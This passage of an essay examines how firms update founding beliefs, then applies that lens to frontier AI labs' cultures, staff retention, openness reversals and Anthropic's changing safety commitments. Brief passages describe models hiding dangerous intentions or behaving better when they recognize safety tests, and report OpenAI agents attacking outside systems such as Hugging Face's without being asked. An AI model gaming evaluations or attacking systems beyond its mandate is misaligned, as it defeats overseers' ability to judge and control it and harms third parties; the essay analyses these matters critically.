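Part of the decision had also been made without senior managers. Intel's factories gave priority to the products that earned the most per silicon wafer, so production gradually shifted from memory chips to microprocessors while the company still regarded itself as a memory company. Employees could act against the official belief without questioning it, because the rule depended only on profit margins. A similar rule at Polaroid would have favored film.

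Intel also had less to unlearn. It gave up a belief about which chips to make, but it still designed chips, made them in its own factories and earned a profit on each one. Polaroid would have had to give up its belief about where profit came from. Both were second-order changes, but Polaroid's would have affected far more of the company.

Intel's culture may also have helped, because its norm of constructive confrontation made it respectable to disagree about memory chips. But the two companies differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much this norm mattered, and no one measured how widely or firmly employees at either company held its values. Intel also left the memory business only after several years of tougher competition, when much of the change had already taken place in its factories.

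### Why famous cases give no rate of failure

Suppose 200 companies face a new technology, 100 with firm founding beliefs and 100 without, and 20 in each group go bankrupt. The bankruptcy rate is 20% in both groups, so the beliefs made no difference. But a writer who looks for bankrupt companies with firm beliefs will find 20, and could tell a convincing story about how the belief prevented change in each one. To notice the mistake, the writer would also have to count the 80 companies that kept their firm beliefs and survived, and the 100 companies without such beliefs.

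Companies that were right to resist a change are particularly easy to miss, because few people write case studies about a manufacturer that ignored a fashionable technology that later failed.

Kodak may not fit its reputation as probably the best-known example of a company that clung to film. In Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti compares the situation of health-care executives to that of Polaroid and Kodak in the 1990s. But Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, studied internal documents, speeches and financial filings from the half-century before Kodak's bankruptcy and found "limited evidence of inertia". From the 1980s onwards, Kodak set up separate units for digital technology, incubated start-ups and bought firms with promising imaging technologies. It also brought several digital products to market.

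If Vinokurova is right, Kodak tried hard to change and failed anyway. Its efforts may still have been too slow or poorly chosen, but a bankruptcy alone does not show that a company refused to learn. The Stanford project avoids much of this problem because its researchers chose the firms before they knew which would fail.

### Slow change and harmful change

When a company keeps an outdated model, outsiders can't tell whether its managers have failed to notice that it is outdated or have decided that changing it would be worse.

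Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of failing in any five-year period under its present model. A better model would reduce this to 10%, but the upheaval of introducing it would add a separate 15% risk of failure at the start.

| Chance of failing within | Keep the old model | Change to the better model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 23.5% |
| 10 years | 36% | 31% |

The firm should keep the inferior model if it expects its industry to change again within five years, and switch if it expects the better model to remain suitable for ten. Managers in both situations could agree on which model is better, so their decision is not evidence of how well they learn.

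Baron and colleagues similarly argue from their results that, in some circumstances, a firm may do better by keeping a second-best or even third-best model than by switching rapidly between models that are each the best for a short time. Hannan and colleagues looked for particular changes that improved performance and found almost none, although most changes were too rare in their data for a modest benefit to show up. They also report that changing a model was similarly harmful in the technology boom of the late 1990s and the crash that followed. Keeping a founding model was therefore not obviously a mistake, even in a volatile industry.

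Employment models are only one kind of founding belief, however. A firm that abandons the commitment model tells its employees that it has changed its idea of why they work there, whereas Intel could stop making memory chips without telling its remaining engineers this. The Stanford results are therefore better evidence about the harm from breaking an understanding with employees than about the harm from changing a product or technical strategy.

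Changing a strong culture may drive away more employees, because people who joined a firm for its values have more reason to leave when those values change. Baron and colleagues found some support for this among firms that replaced one of the five main models with an unusual combination. Turnover was higher in firms that had given up a commitment or star model than in those that had given up one of the others, but the comparison involved only 15 firms and the difference was borderline significant. If the difference is real, a strong culture may delay change even when everyone can see that a belief is wrong, because abandoning the belief would drive away the people who joined for it.

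Such departures could also have a benefit that the Stanford project did not measure. The long-serving employees who left probably held views closest to the founder's, and their replacements joined a firm with a different model. If these newcomers helped as they do in March's simulation, a firm that survived the upheaval might find it easier to change again, but researchers would have to follow it through a second change to find out.

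## Applying the findings to AI labs: strength of culture and pace of change

Like the young firms in the Stanford project, frontier AI labs grew fast and had founders with firm ideas about what the company was for. Several labs also published their beliefs about AI, so an outsider can compare what a lab believed at a known date with what it did later. It is much harder to tell how strong the labs' cultures are, or how volatile their industry is in Sørensen's sense.

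### Beliefs about models, risks and strategy

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Fortune (2026) reviewed its filings and found that in 2016 and 2017 OpenAI described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and wanted to share its plans openly. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. When OpenAI set up a company to raise money in 2019, it said it could create the most value by developing new technology, "not commercial products".

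Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They set out their beliefs most fully in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 8, 2023). They expected models to keep improving as developers used more computing power, and put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%.

Meta was 21 years old when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Personal Superintelligence* on July 30, 2025, so the beliefs in it are newer than the company. In about 2014, soon after Google bought DeepMind, the mission on DeepMind's website was "Solve Intelligence", according to a copy of DeepMind's *Who We Are*. Google later merged DeepMind with its own Google Brain team. On an undated page, Google DeepMind now describes its aim as building AI "safely and responsibly".

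| Lab and date | Models | Risks | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | AGI is possible, but its timing is uncertain | A late race could leave no time for safety | Build leading models; help a safety-conscious rival that gets close first |
| Anthropic, 2023 | More computing power predictably improves models | Nobody knows how to make very capable systems behave reliably | Do safety research on leading models, using several methods |
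| Meta, 2025 | Superintelligence is "now in sight" | AI could replace much of society instead of empowering people | Give everyone a personal superintelligence; be careful about what to open source |
| Google DeepMind, undated | AGI could bring one of history's greatest transformations | Developers need a broad approach to responsibility and safety | Solve hard scientific and engineering problems |

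Evidence could contradict some of these beliefs much more easily than others. Anthropic's claim about computing power is a forecast. If much larger training runs stopped producing better models, the lab would probably find out within months. OpenAI's wish for AGI to benefit everyone is a value, so no experiment could show it to be false.

Strategic beliefs are especially hard to check from inside a lab. Anthropic gave several reasons why safety research needs leading models, including that some methods work only on large ones. But because its researchers use large models, they never see what they would have achieved with small ones. Van den Steen's software company likewise never saw what would have happened if it had sold licenses.

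Two of the labs also made changing their minds a norm. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its whole picture of rapid progress might be "completely wrongheaded", that its work on AI might have biased it, and that it would change direction if the evidence favored other research. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed "Adaptability" as one of OpenAI's five principles and promised to explain when, how and why the company's principles changed. Both statements concern the content of the culture and, like the values other companies proclaim, are weak evidence of how employees behave.

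### Consensus, intensity and content inside the labs

Chatman and colleagues surveyed norms at technology firms, but no similar survey of a frontier lab appears to have been published. One of the most detailed staff accounts is Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), which he wrote three weeks after leaving. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 in his first year, and by the end of that year he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues.

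French-Owen warned readers not to think of OpenAI as a "single monolith". Employees' goals and views depended on their team and when they had joined, and the longest-serving were most likely to see it as a research lab or a nonprofit. If he is right, there was little consensus about what OpenAI was for, and the people closest to its founding beliefs were a shrinking share of the staff.

Employees seem to have agreed more about how to work. They started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, existed before the company decided to launch one. A team of about 17 people then built the product in seven weeks. French-Owen wrote that OpenAI "changes direction on a dime". OpenAI is similar in this way to Marlow, the lift maker where everyone has to try something new each month.

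But switching quickly between products is mostly first-order learning. A team can drop a prototype without questioning whether larger models will keep getting better or whether its company should be building them. French-Owen's account is also limited. He worked at OpenAI for little more than a year and described the account as a "little window" into a big place.

For the other labs, there is more evidence about which employees stay than about what they think. The table uses research from the venture capital firm SignalFire, as reported in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* and Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*. The yearly departures are calculated from the two-year figures, assuming the same proportion left each year.

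| Company | Staff still there after two years | Departures per year | Engineers hired per engineer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 1.17 (Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 2.07 |

Anthropic had the highest retention, but its lead over Google DeepMind was tiny. The Stanford project's firms lost about 13% of their employees in an average year, so both labs' retention was close to normal for young technology companies.

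The figure for Anthropic also covers only people hired between 2021 and early 2023. According to Contrary Research, Anthropic had 1,097 employees in 2025, 471% more than in 2022, which implies about 190 in 2022. It probably had around 5,000 by fall 2026, judging from the revenue per employee in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. High retention among a few hundred early recruits is little evidence of what the thousands hired later believe.

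Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits its retention of staff to "alignment with the mission", and says that some of his employees refused even to talk to Zuckerberg about a job. Turning down a very large offer is better evidence of intensity than merely staying. But people had other reasons to stay. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), the company's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $350 billion that November, which would have given any employee with shares a financial reason to stay. Michael Shamos, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Mint that the preference for Anthropic may be cyclical, because engineers want to work wherever the best model is.

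Consensus at Google DeepMind is even harder to judge. DeepMind set out to build general AI, while Google Brain began by exploring how AI could improve Google's products. Merging them may have left two cultures in one lab, as in Weber and Camerer's experiment, and it would not be possible to tell from low turnover whether this had happened.

### Disagreement, and who leaves

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day.

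Many of the labs' leaders signed the letter too, which suggests it was not a revolt by the staff. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. An employee could therefore sign it and still agree with everything the lab was doing.

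The letter is therefore better evidence that people at rival labs share a belief about risk than that they disagree with their employers. It is also a poor measure of how many share that belief. French-Owen's figure for OpenAI, the estimate for Anthropic and the 6,000 in the Wikipedia article *Google DeepMind* add up to about 14,000 employees at those three labs alone. The 1,224 signers Mowshowitz counts would be less than 9% of that total, and nobody knows what the other employees thought.

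Employees can also disagree by resigning, which takes a greater sacrifice. Amodei and six colleagues founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI over safety, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, later left OpenAI to join Anthropic.

People who resign over safety are more likely to think that the lab takes its founding beliefs about risk too lightly than to reject those beliefs. They are enforcing a norm, like a fitter at Harrow who objects when a colleague skips a check, so a public resignation can be a sign of intensity as well as of weak consensus. Some critics also stay. According to The State of AI, a website about the industry, Hubinger, a researcher who leads work on alignment science at Anthropic, has warned publicly about dangers that a company preparing to sell shares would have reason to play down.

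Yann LeCun, who set up Meta's AI research lab in 2013, argued for years that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, would not lead to human-level intelligence. He left at the end of 2025, after Meta had committed itself more firmly to them. Meta lost a distinguished researcher who was slowing it down if he is wrong about the models, but who, if he is right, was the kind of dissenter that March's simulated organization needed to correct a false belief.

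Departures can make views within each lab more uniform without reducing disagreement in the industry. When the people most worried about safety move from OpenAI to Anthropic, both labs become more united. Staff at each lab then hear the other side's arguments from a competitor they have reasons to distrust, and less often from colleagues.

### Seventeen new leaders

The labs' products overtake one another quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 tests of language models into an index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

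The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but Epoch counted models, not companies. Epoch's dates show that o1-mini gave way to o1, o3-pro to GPT-5, and GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, all made by OpenAI. Some leads are also too small to be meaningful. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In the later table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 0.29 points, but each score has a margin of error of several points.

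Frequent changes of leader are a different kind of volatility from the one Sørensen measured, which was how strongly an industry's shares respond to the stock market. A new leader every seven weeks shows that rivals improve quickly, but it doesn't show that anyone's assumptions have become false. Anthropic expected in 2023 that models would improve rapidly with more computing power. If they do, leaders will keep changing and that belief will keep looking right. If no model improved for a year, the index might be much calmer, but the labs would have far more to reconsider.

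### The first public accounts

Until recently, no one could calculate Sørensen's measure for an independent frontier lab, because none had listed its shares. Google and Meta are listed, but most of their income comes from advertising. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, listed in June 2026. Anthropic followed on November 19, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company. The article also reports that OpenAI is considering a listing in 2027.

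It will take time to estimate Anthropic's beta. The standard error of a beta is approximately

s / (m × √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the share's own daily movements, m is that of the market's movements, and n is the number of trading days. If s is 4% and m is 1.2%, the standard error after 20 days is about 0.75, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.5 on either side of the estimate. After 250 days, it would still extend about 0.4 on either side. Telecommunications and computers, the two industries compared earlier, were only 0.7 apart.

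Anthropic's accounts are already more useful. US rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, although the quarterly figures need not be audited. The table combines numbers from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The first-quarter figures for 2026 and the second-quarter revenue are calculated from the other numbers.

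| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | As a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion | −772% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion | −176% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | −$1.67 billion | −35% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.5 billion | $0.97 billion | 8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion | −3% |

These results vary widely, but that does not make them unreliable in Sørensen's sense, because he measures reliability by how much results vary around a predicted level. Much of the variation comes from rapid growth, and two years and three quarters of results are not enough to separate a trend from surprises. The choice of measure also matters a great deal. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, mainly because of a non-cash charge on notes that investors could convert into shares.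 The charge grew because the company had become more valuable, so a researcher who used net income would record that increase in value as poor performance.

Google DeepMind's British company also publishes accounts, which report revenue of £1.33 billion in 2024. But a subsidiary that works mainly for its parent earns roughly what the parent decides to pay, so steady profits would not be evidence of a strong culture.

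### What carries over from other companies

Van den Steen's explanation of shared beliefs seems to fit the labs well, because people who think advanced AI is impossible are unlikely to apply. Experienced recruits often come from rivals. French-Owen noticed a steady flow of engineers from Meta to OpenAI, and Zuckerberg recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These recruits may bring new views on safety rules or products, but they probably share the industry's belief in large models. They are therefore much less useful for correcting that belief than the recruits in March's simulation, whose beliefs were random.

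Audia and colleagues' finding that success makes people persist is also relevant to AI labs. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that several supposed barriers to progress, such as logical reasoning, had fallen since 2019, and that this had made most of its staff more confident that progress would continue. That is a reasonable response to evidence, but Polaroid's managers also had good evidence for their confidence in film until the market changed.

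The statistical findings apply much less well to AI labs. With only five labs, the correlation between culture and any result would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so even a strong relationship would probably go undetected. Rapid hiring also quickly makes any measure of culture outdated. A survey of all OpenAI's staff when French-Owen joined would have missed at least two-thirds of the people working there a year later.

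It is also too early to see whether the founding beliefs will outlast the founders. Altman, Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, still run their companies or labs. Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide how to use it. According to Mint, each founder could sell up to 98% of the stock they held at the listing and still keep a say. Intel's Grove had to imagine what a new chief executive would do. Outside shareholders could not impose one on Anthropic, although a separate trust elects four of its seven directors.

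Labs can test their beliefs directly by experiment, which gives them an advantage over most companies in this research. An employee who doubts that a larger model will be better can train models of two sizes and compare them. In this respect, labs are closer to Brahm and Poblete's model than to March's, in which nobody can observe the world. However, the experiments need a great deal of computing power, and managers decide who gets it.

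Experiments help less with the most serious risks. Anthropic warned in 2023 that if safety turns out to be unsolvable, the evidence might look reassuring until very powerful systems exist. Suppose a safe model would pass a test 99% of the time and a dangerous one 90% of the time, because it can hide its intentions. Someone who thought the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous should be only 52% sure that it is safe after it passes. Passing many similar tests might add little, since a model that can hide its intentions in one test can probably hide them in the others. A lab that stays worried after years of good results is therefore not necessarily stubborn, but it should be able to say what result would make it worry less.

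### A test for slow updating

A fair test of whether a lab is slow to update starts with a belief that the lab stated before the evidence arrived and that was specific enough to be proved wrong. Anthropic's estimate of "greater than 10%", for example, will hardly be refuted if no human-level AI exists by 2033. index.vn finds that OpenAI's 2026 principles contain fewer commitments by OpenAI and more suggestions for everyone else than its Charter does, which makes it harder to show that the company was wrong. Researchers should also list the beliefs before looking at what happened to them, so that the list includes those the lab was right to keep.

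The next step is to establish when the lab could have known that the belief was wrong. There is seldom a single date, because an early result against the belief may be a fluke. It is therefore best to record both when that result appeared and when somebody else confirmed it, and to measure the lab's delay from each.

Researchers then need the date and cost of the change. Rewriting a web page costs almost nothing, whereas postponing a model can lose a lab customers. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. When a change is expensive, a lab may change its mind long before it changes its policy. "Pacing the Frontier" says that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone, so a lab that keeps up its pace may want to slow down but be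 unable to.

Comparing two labs helps to separate these explanations. Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, both announce in January that every model passing their safety tests is fit for release. In March, researchers show that models can recognize the tests and behave better during them. Alder adds new checks in May and postpones a model by six weeks, while Birch adds none until December. Birch took nine months to respond and Alder took two, but if Birch's managers acknowledged the problem in April, they changed their minds within a month and spent the other eight developing checks that Alder already had.

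The comparison fails if both labs are wrong for the same reason. If every lab believes that larger models will keep improving, they might all be equally late to notice that the improvement has stopped, and none would look slow compared with the others. An outside forecast from the same date would then be a better standard.

It also helps to compare how quickly a lab tightens its rules with how quickly it loosens them. Altman wrote in 2026 that OpenAI would be "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and would relax its limits as evidence accumulated. A lab that follows this policy should tighten a rule on fairly weak evidence and loosen one only on strong evidence. Suppose it instead loosens rules within weeks but takes most of a year to tighten them. If the evidence is equally good and the changes are equally expensive, neither general slowness nor cost can explain the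 difference.

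## What AI labs did when evidence went against their stated beliefs

Frontier labs have reversed some of their best-known policies, but a change in policy doesn't always mean a change in belief. Suppose Birch, one of the two invented labs, has promised to test every model for three months and then cuts this to one. Birch has learned from evidence if its staff looked back and found that the last two months of testing had never revealed anything. But if they still think three months is right, and agreed to the cut because they are tired of Alder releasing its models first, Birch is accommodating a rival without having changed its view of testing.

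If Alder slowed down, Birch should go back to three months if it had only accommodated Alder, but stay at one if it had learned. A lab can also accommodate a rival and learn at the same time, because it may have been wrong about how its rivals would behave.

### Openness at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's founders qualified their promise to share the company's work from the start, so its later move away from openness was less of a break with its founding beliefs than it appears. In January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. OpenAI published the email in 2024. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI also said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

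The best example of OpenAI learning from evidence about openness is its release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019. In February, it withheld the full model, saying it feared that people would misuse it. It released smaller versions first and watched what people did with them. In November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, it published the full model.

OpenAI's next steps are harder to interpret. In 2020, when it already had a company to finance, it sold access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the model. In 2023, it declined to reveal GPT-4's size or training data, citing both competition and safety. Either reason would justify the same secrecy, so an outsider can't tell which mattered.

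OpenAI returned to openness after a rival succeeded with an open model. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Eleven days later, Altman wrote in a public question session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that open source was not the company's highest priority. On August 5, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss.

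Those eleven days produced little new evidence about the dangers of open weights, but they showed how popular a free model could be. The timing therefore suggests accommodation. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the danger by training a version of it to be as harmful as possible and comparing that version with one of its closed models. But it ran this test after Altman had called for a new strategy, and it kept its best models closed.

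In a July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that open-source AI was good for Meta and safer for the world. His argument was partly commercial, since Meta did not sell access to its models and did not want to depend on a competitor's. In April of that year, he had told an interviewer that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing them would be irresponsible.

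Meta had released the weights of its Llama models, but their successor, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 as a closed model. In August, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the US government to lower barriers for open models. Meta may have decided to open only the models it considers safe, or only those it doesn't expect to earn much from, and both rules could produce the same releases.

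Both companies had announced their exceptions in advance, so it is difficult to accuse them of breaking their word. It is also difficult to show that they were slow to revise their beliefs, because almost any decision about openness would have fit what they had said.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it deals with catastrophic risks. If a model gained certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*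 (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

This promise depended on a prediction about how other companies and governments would respond. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of the policy on February 24, 2026, it explained that it had expected the thresholds to create agreement about risk (Anthropic, 2026). Once a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic planned to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected governments to be helping by the time the necessary safeguards became too difficult for one company.

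Within months of Anthropic adopting its safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and Anthropic built better filters against requests for help with weapons. But it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed the framework's risk thresholds. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.

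Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic quoted a report in which the research institute RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

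| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing protections | Show that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make new and far deadlier ones | Apply equally strong protections to more uses | Show the same for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
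| Greatly accelerate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work and publish reviewed risk reports | Show that even leading states and malicious insiders could not misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expected to keep meeting its recommendation for the first threshold, but said it could not by itself guarantee the safety of the most advanced systems. The difference between the last two columns suggests that it had not become less worried. It still believed that very capable models needed exceptional protection, but no longer promised to provide it regardless of what its rivals did.

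So Anthropic seems to have learned something about governments and other companies, and to have changed its policy to accommodate them. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave Time a similar explanation, saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that under the new policy Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as good. The policy also includes commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions, which makes the accommodation reversible, as accommodations should be.

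On the day of the announcement, the American defense secretary gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. Those limits were in a separate policy. The dispute may have added to the pressure on Anthropic, but there is no evidence that it influenced the announced policy.

How long Anthropic took to respond depends on which evidence should have changed its mind. RAND published its report in May 2024, 21 months before version 3.0. The American government's preference for competitiveness over regulation was clear 13 months before version 3.0, in January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The ambiguity about biological risk was obvious by May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards as a precaution, but version 3.0 still took another nine months.

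Anthropic had revised the policy three times between the RAND report and version 3.0, so it could have acted sooner. But the hardest requirements applied only to models it had not yet built, and in February 2026 it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused and careless ones overtook it, "has not yet arisen". Changing the rule before it applied is consistent with thinking ahead, but also with enjoying the reputation that came with the promise for as long as the promise required no sacrifice.

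The promise may also have made Anthropic worse at judging evidence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that declaring that a higher threshold had been reached would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Staff may ask for more proof of a scientific answer that would stop their company's main project than of one that wouldn't. The dismissive team treated sales figures this way, but here the cause would be a rule that Anthropic adopted to make itself more careful.

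Critics cared more about whether Anthropic had kept its word than whether it had learned. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting the change openly but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this makes future agreements harder, among labs and between labs and governments.

The defense is that nobody should have treated the promise as final. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared commitments like these to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds faults. He wrote this 14 months before version 3.0, whose development he later led at Anthropic, so he didn't invent the argument to excuse that version. He also suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks. Anthropic does well by that standard,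 since it had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July 8.

Mowshowitz and Karnofsky are talking about different things. People should revise a belief when the evidence changes, but a promise is meant to be kept even when that becomes inconvenient. If one lab tells another that it will pause at a certain threshold, the second lab can plan around that only if the first is unlikely to reconsider. A lab that readily revises its commitments may learn faster but be a worse partner in any agreement to slow down.

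### Anthropic's call to slow down

Less than seven months after dropping the promise, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to.

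Amodei also explained why he had thought differently in 2023. When others proposed a pause that year, he could not see what researchers would do with the extra time. Models could hardly act or deceive then, so studying them to understand those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, researchers could learn a great deal from models, so extra time would be more useful.

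Amodei's change of view looks like learning, because he named the belief, the evidence and his reason for the earlier view. His argument does not depend on what rivals were doing. But he explained his 2023 reasoning three years later, and people often remember their old reasons as better than they were. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have been a fairer standard, since it listed in advance which abilities should lead to a pause, but the company had removed that commitment in February.

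His proposal also followed the logic of version 3.0. The only step Anthropic committed to regardless of what others did was giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Limits on the pace of progress would need agreement among companies and then among governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) calls outside evaluation a serious measure, but objects that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down.

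The step influenced at least one rival. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. This supports Amodei's belief in a "race to the top", in which a careful company sets an example that others feel obliged to match. But such a promise is easy to make, and Altman did not endorse the rest of the plan.

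On November 30, Anthropic went further. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry needed to slow down enough to get safely through a "most treacherous stretch of the journey". Reuters reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not finished. It had also delayed full internal use of one model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused general release of new advanced models.

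None of this depended on what competitors did. Anthropic had warned in February that a developer who paused alone could make the world less safe, but in November it was slowing down slightly, and alone. It had apparently decided that it could delay briefly and remain among the leaders, which does not imply that it considered its position unimportant.

Anthropic showed the same caution in its limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei recommended that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic chose 14 days. If a lab could build its next model in 100 days with the newest model's help, and would work half as fast without it, a 14-day wait would add seven days to the project and a 75-day wait would add about 38. The actual delay from a 14-day wait is probably shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous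 model. Reuters interprets the shorter wait as a sign of investor pressure. Amodei said the wait might become longer.

Money could also explain the announcement, since Anthropic had listed its shares only 11 days earlier. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the news. If investors reward a delay, it is poor evidence that the company made a sacrifice. However, *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post by Tech Trenches, notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. It also reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk in its October prospectus. If so, the company did not invent the delay in November to please the market.

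Tech Trenches mainly objects that only Anthropic knows when training would otherwise have begun. Anthropic had released new versions of two models three weeks before the announcement, so customers had noticed no shortage. Some of what Anthropic says it gave up is easier to believe. Amodei said the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Embedded evaluators could confirm this, and perhaps the training dates too.

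Amodei wrote that Anthropic's theory of how it makes the world safer "remains the same today". The theory is that a careful company should build leading models because others will copy its precautions. As evidence, he said that when a responsible practice attracted new recruits to Anthropic, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies almost always became more interested in the practice.

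Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates mention a practice because they want to seem a good cultural fit. He also argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to race toward both more powerful AI and better precautions. Nobody can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic, so the company can learn a lot about individual precautions but very little about whether it should be building the models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not name a test result that would make it stop, so outsiders could not tell when it was late in doing so.

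### OpenAI after the summer incidents

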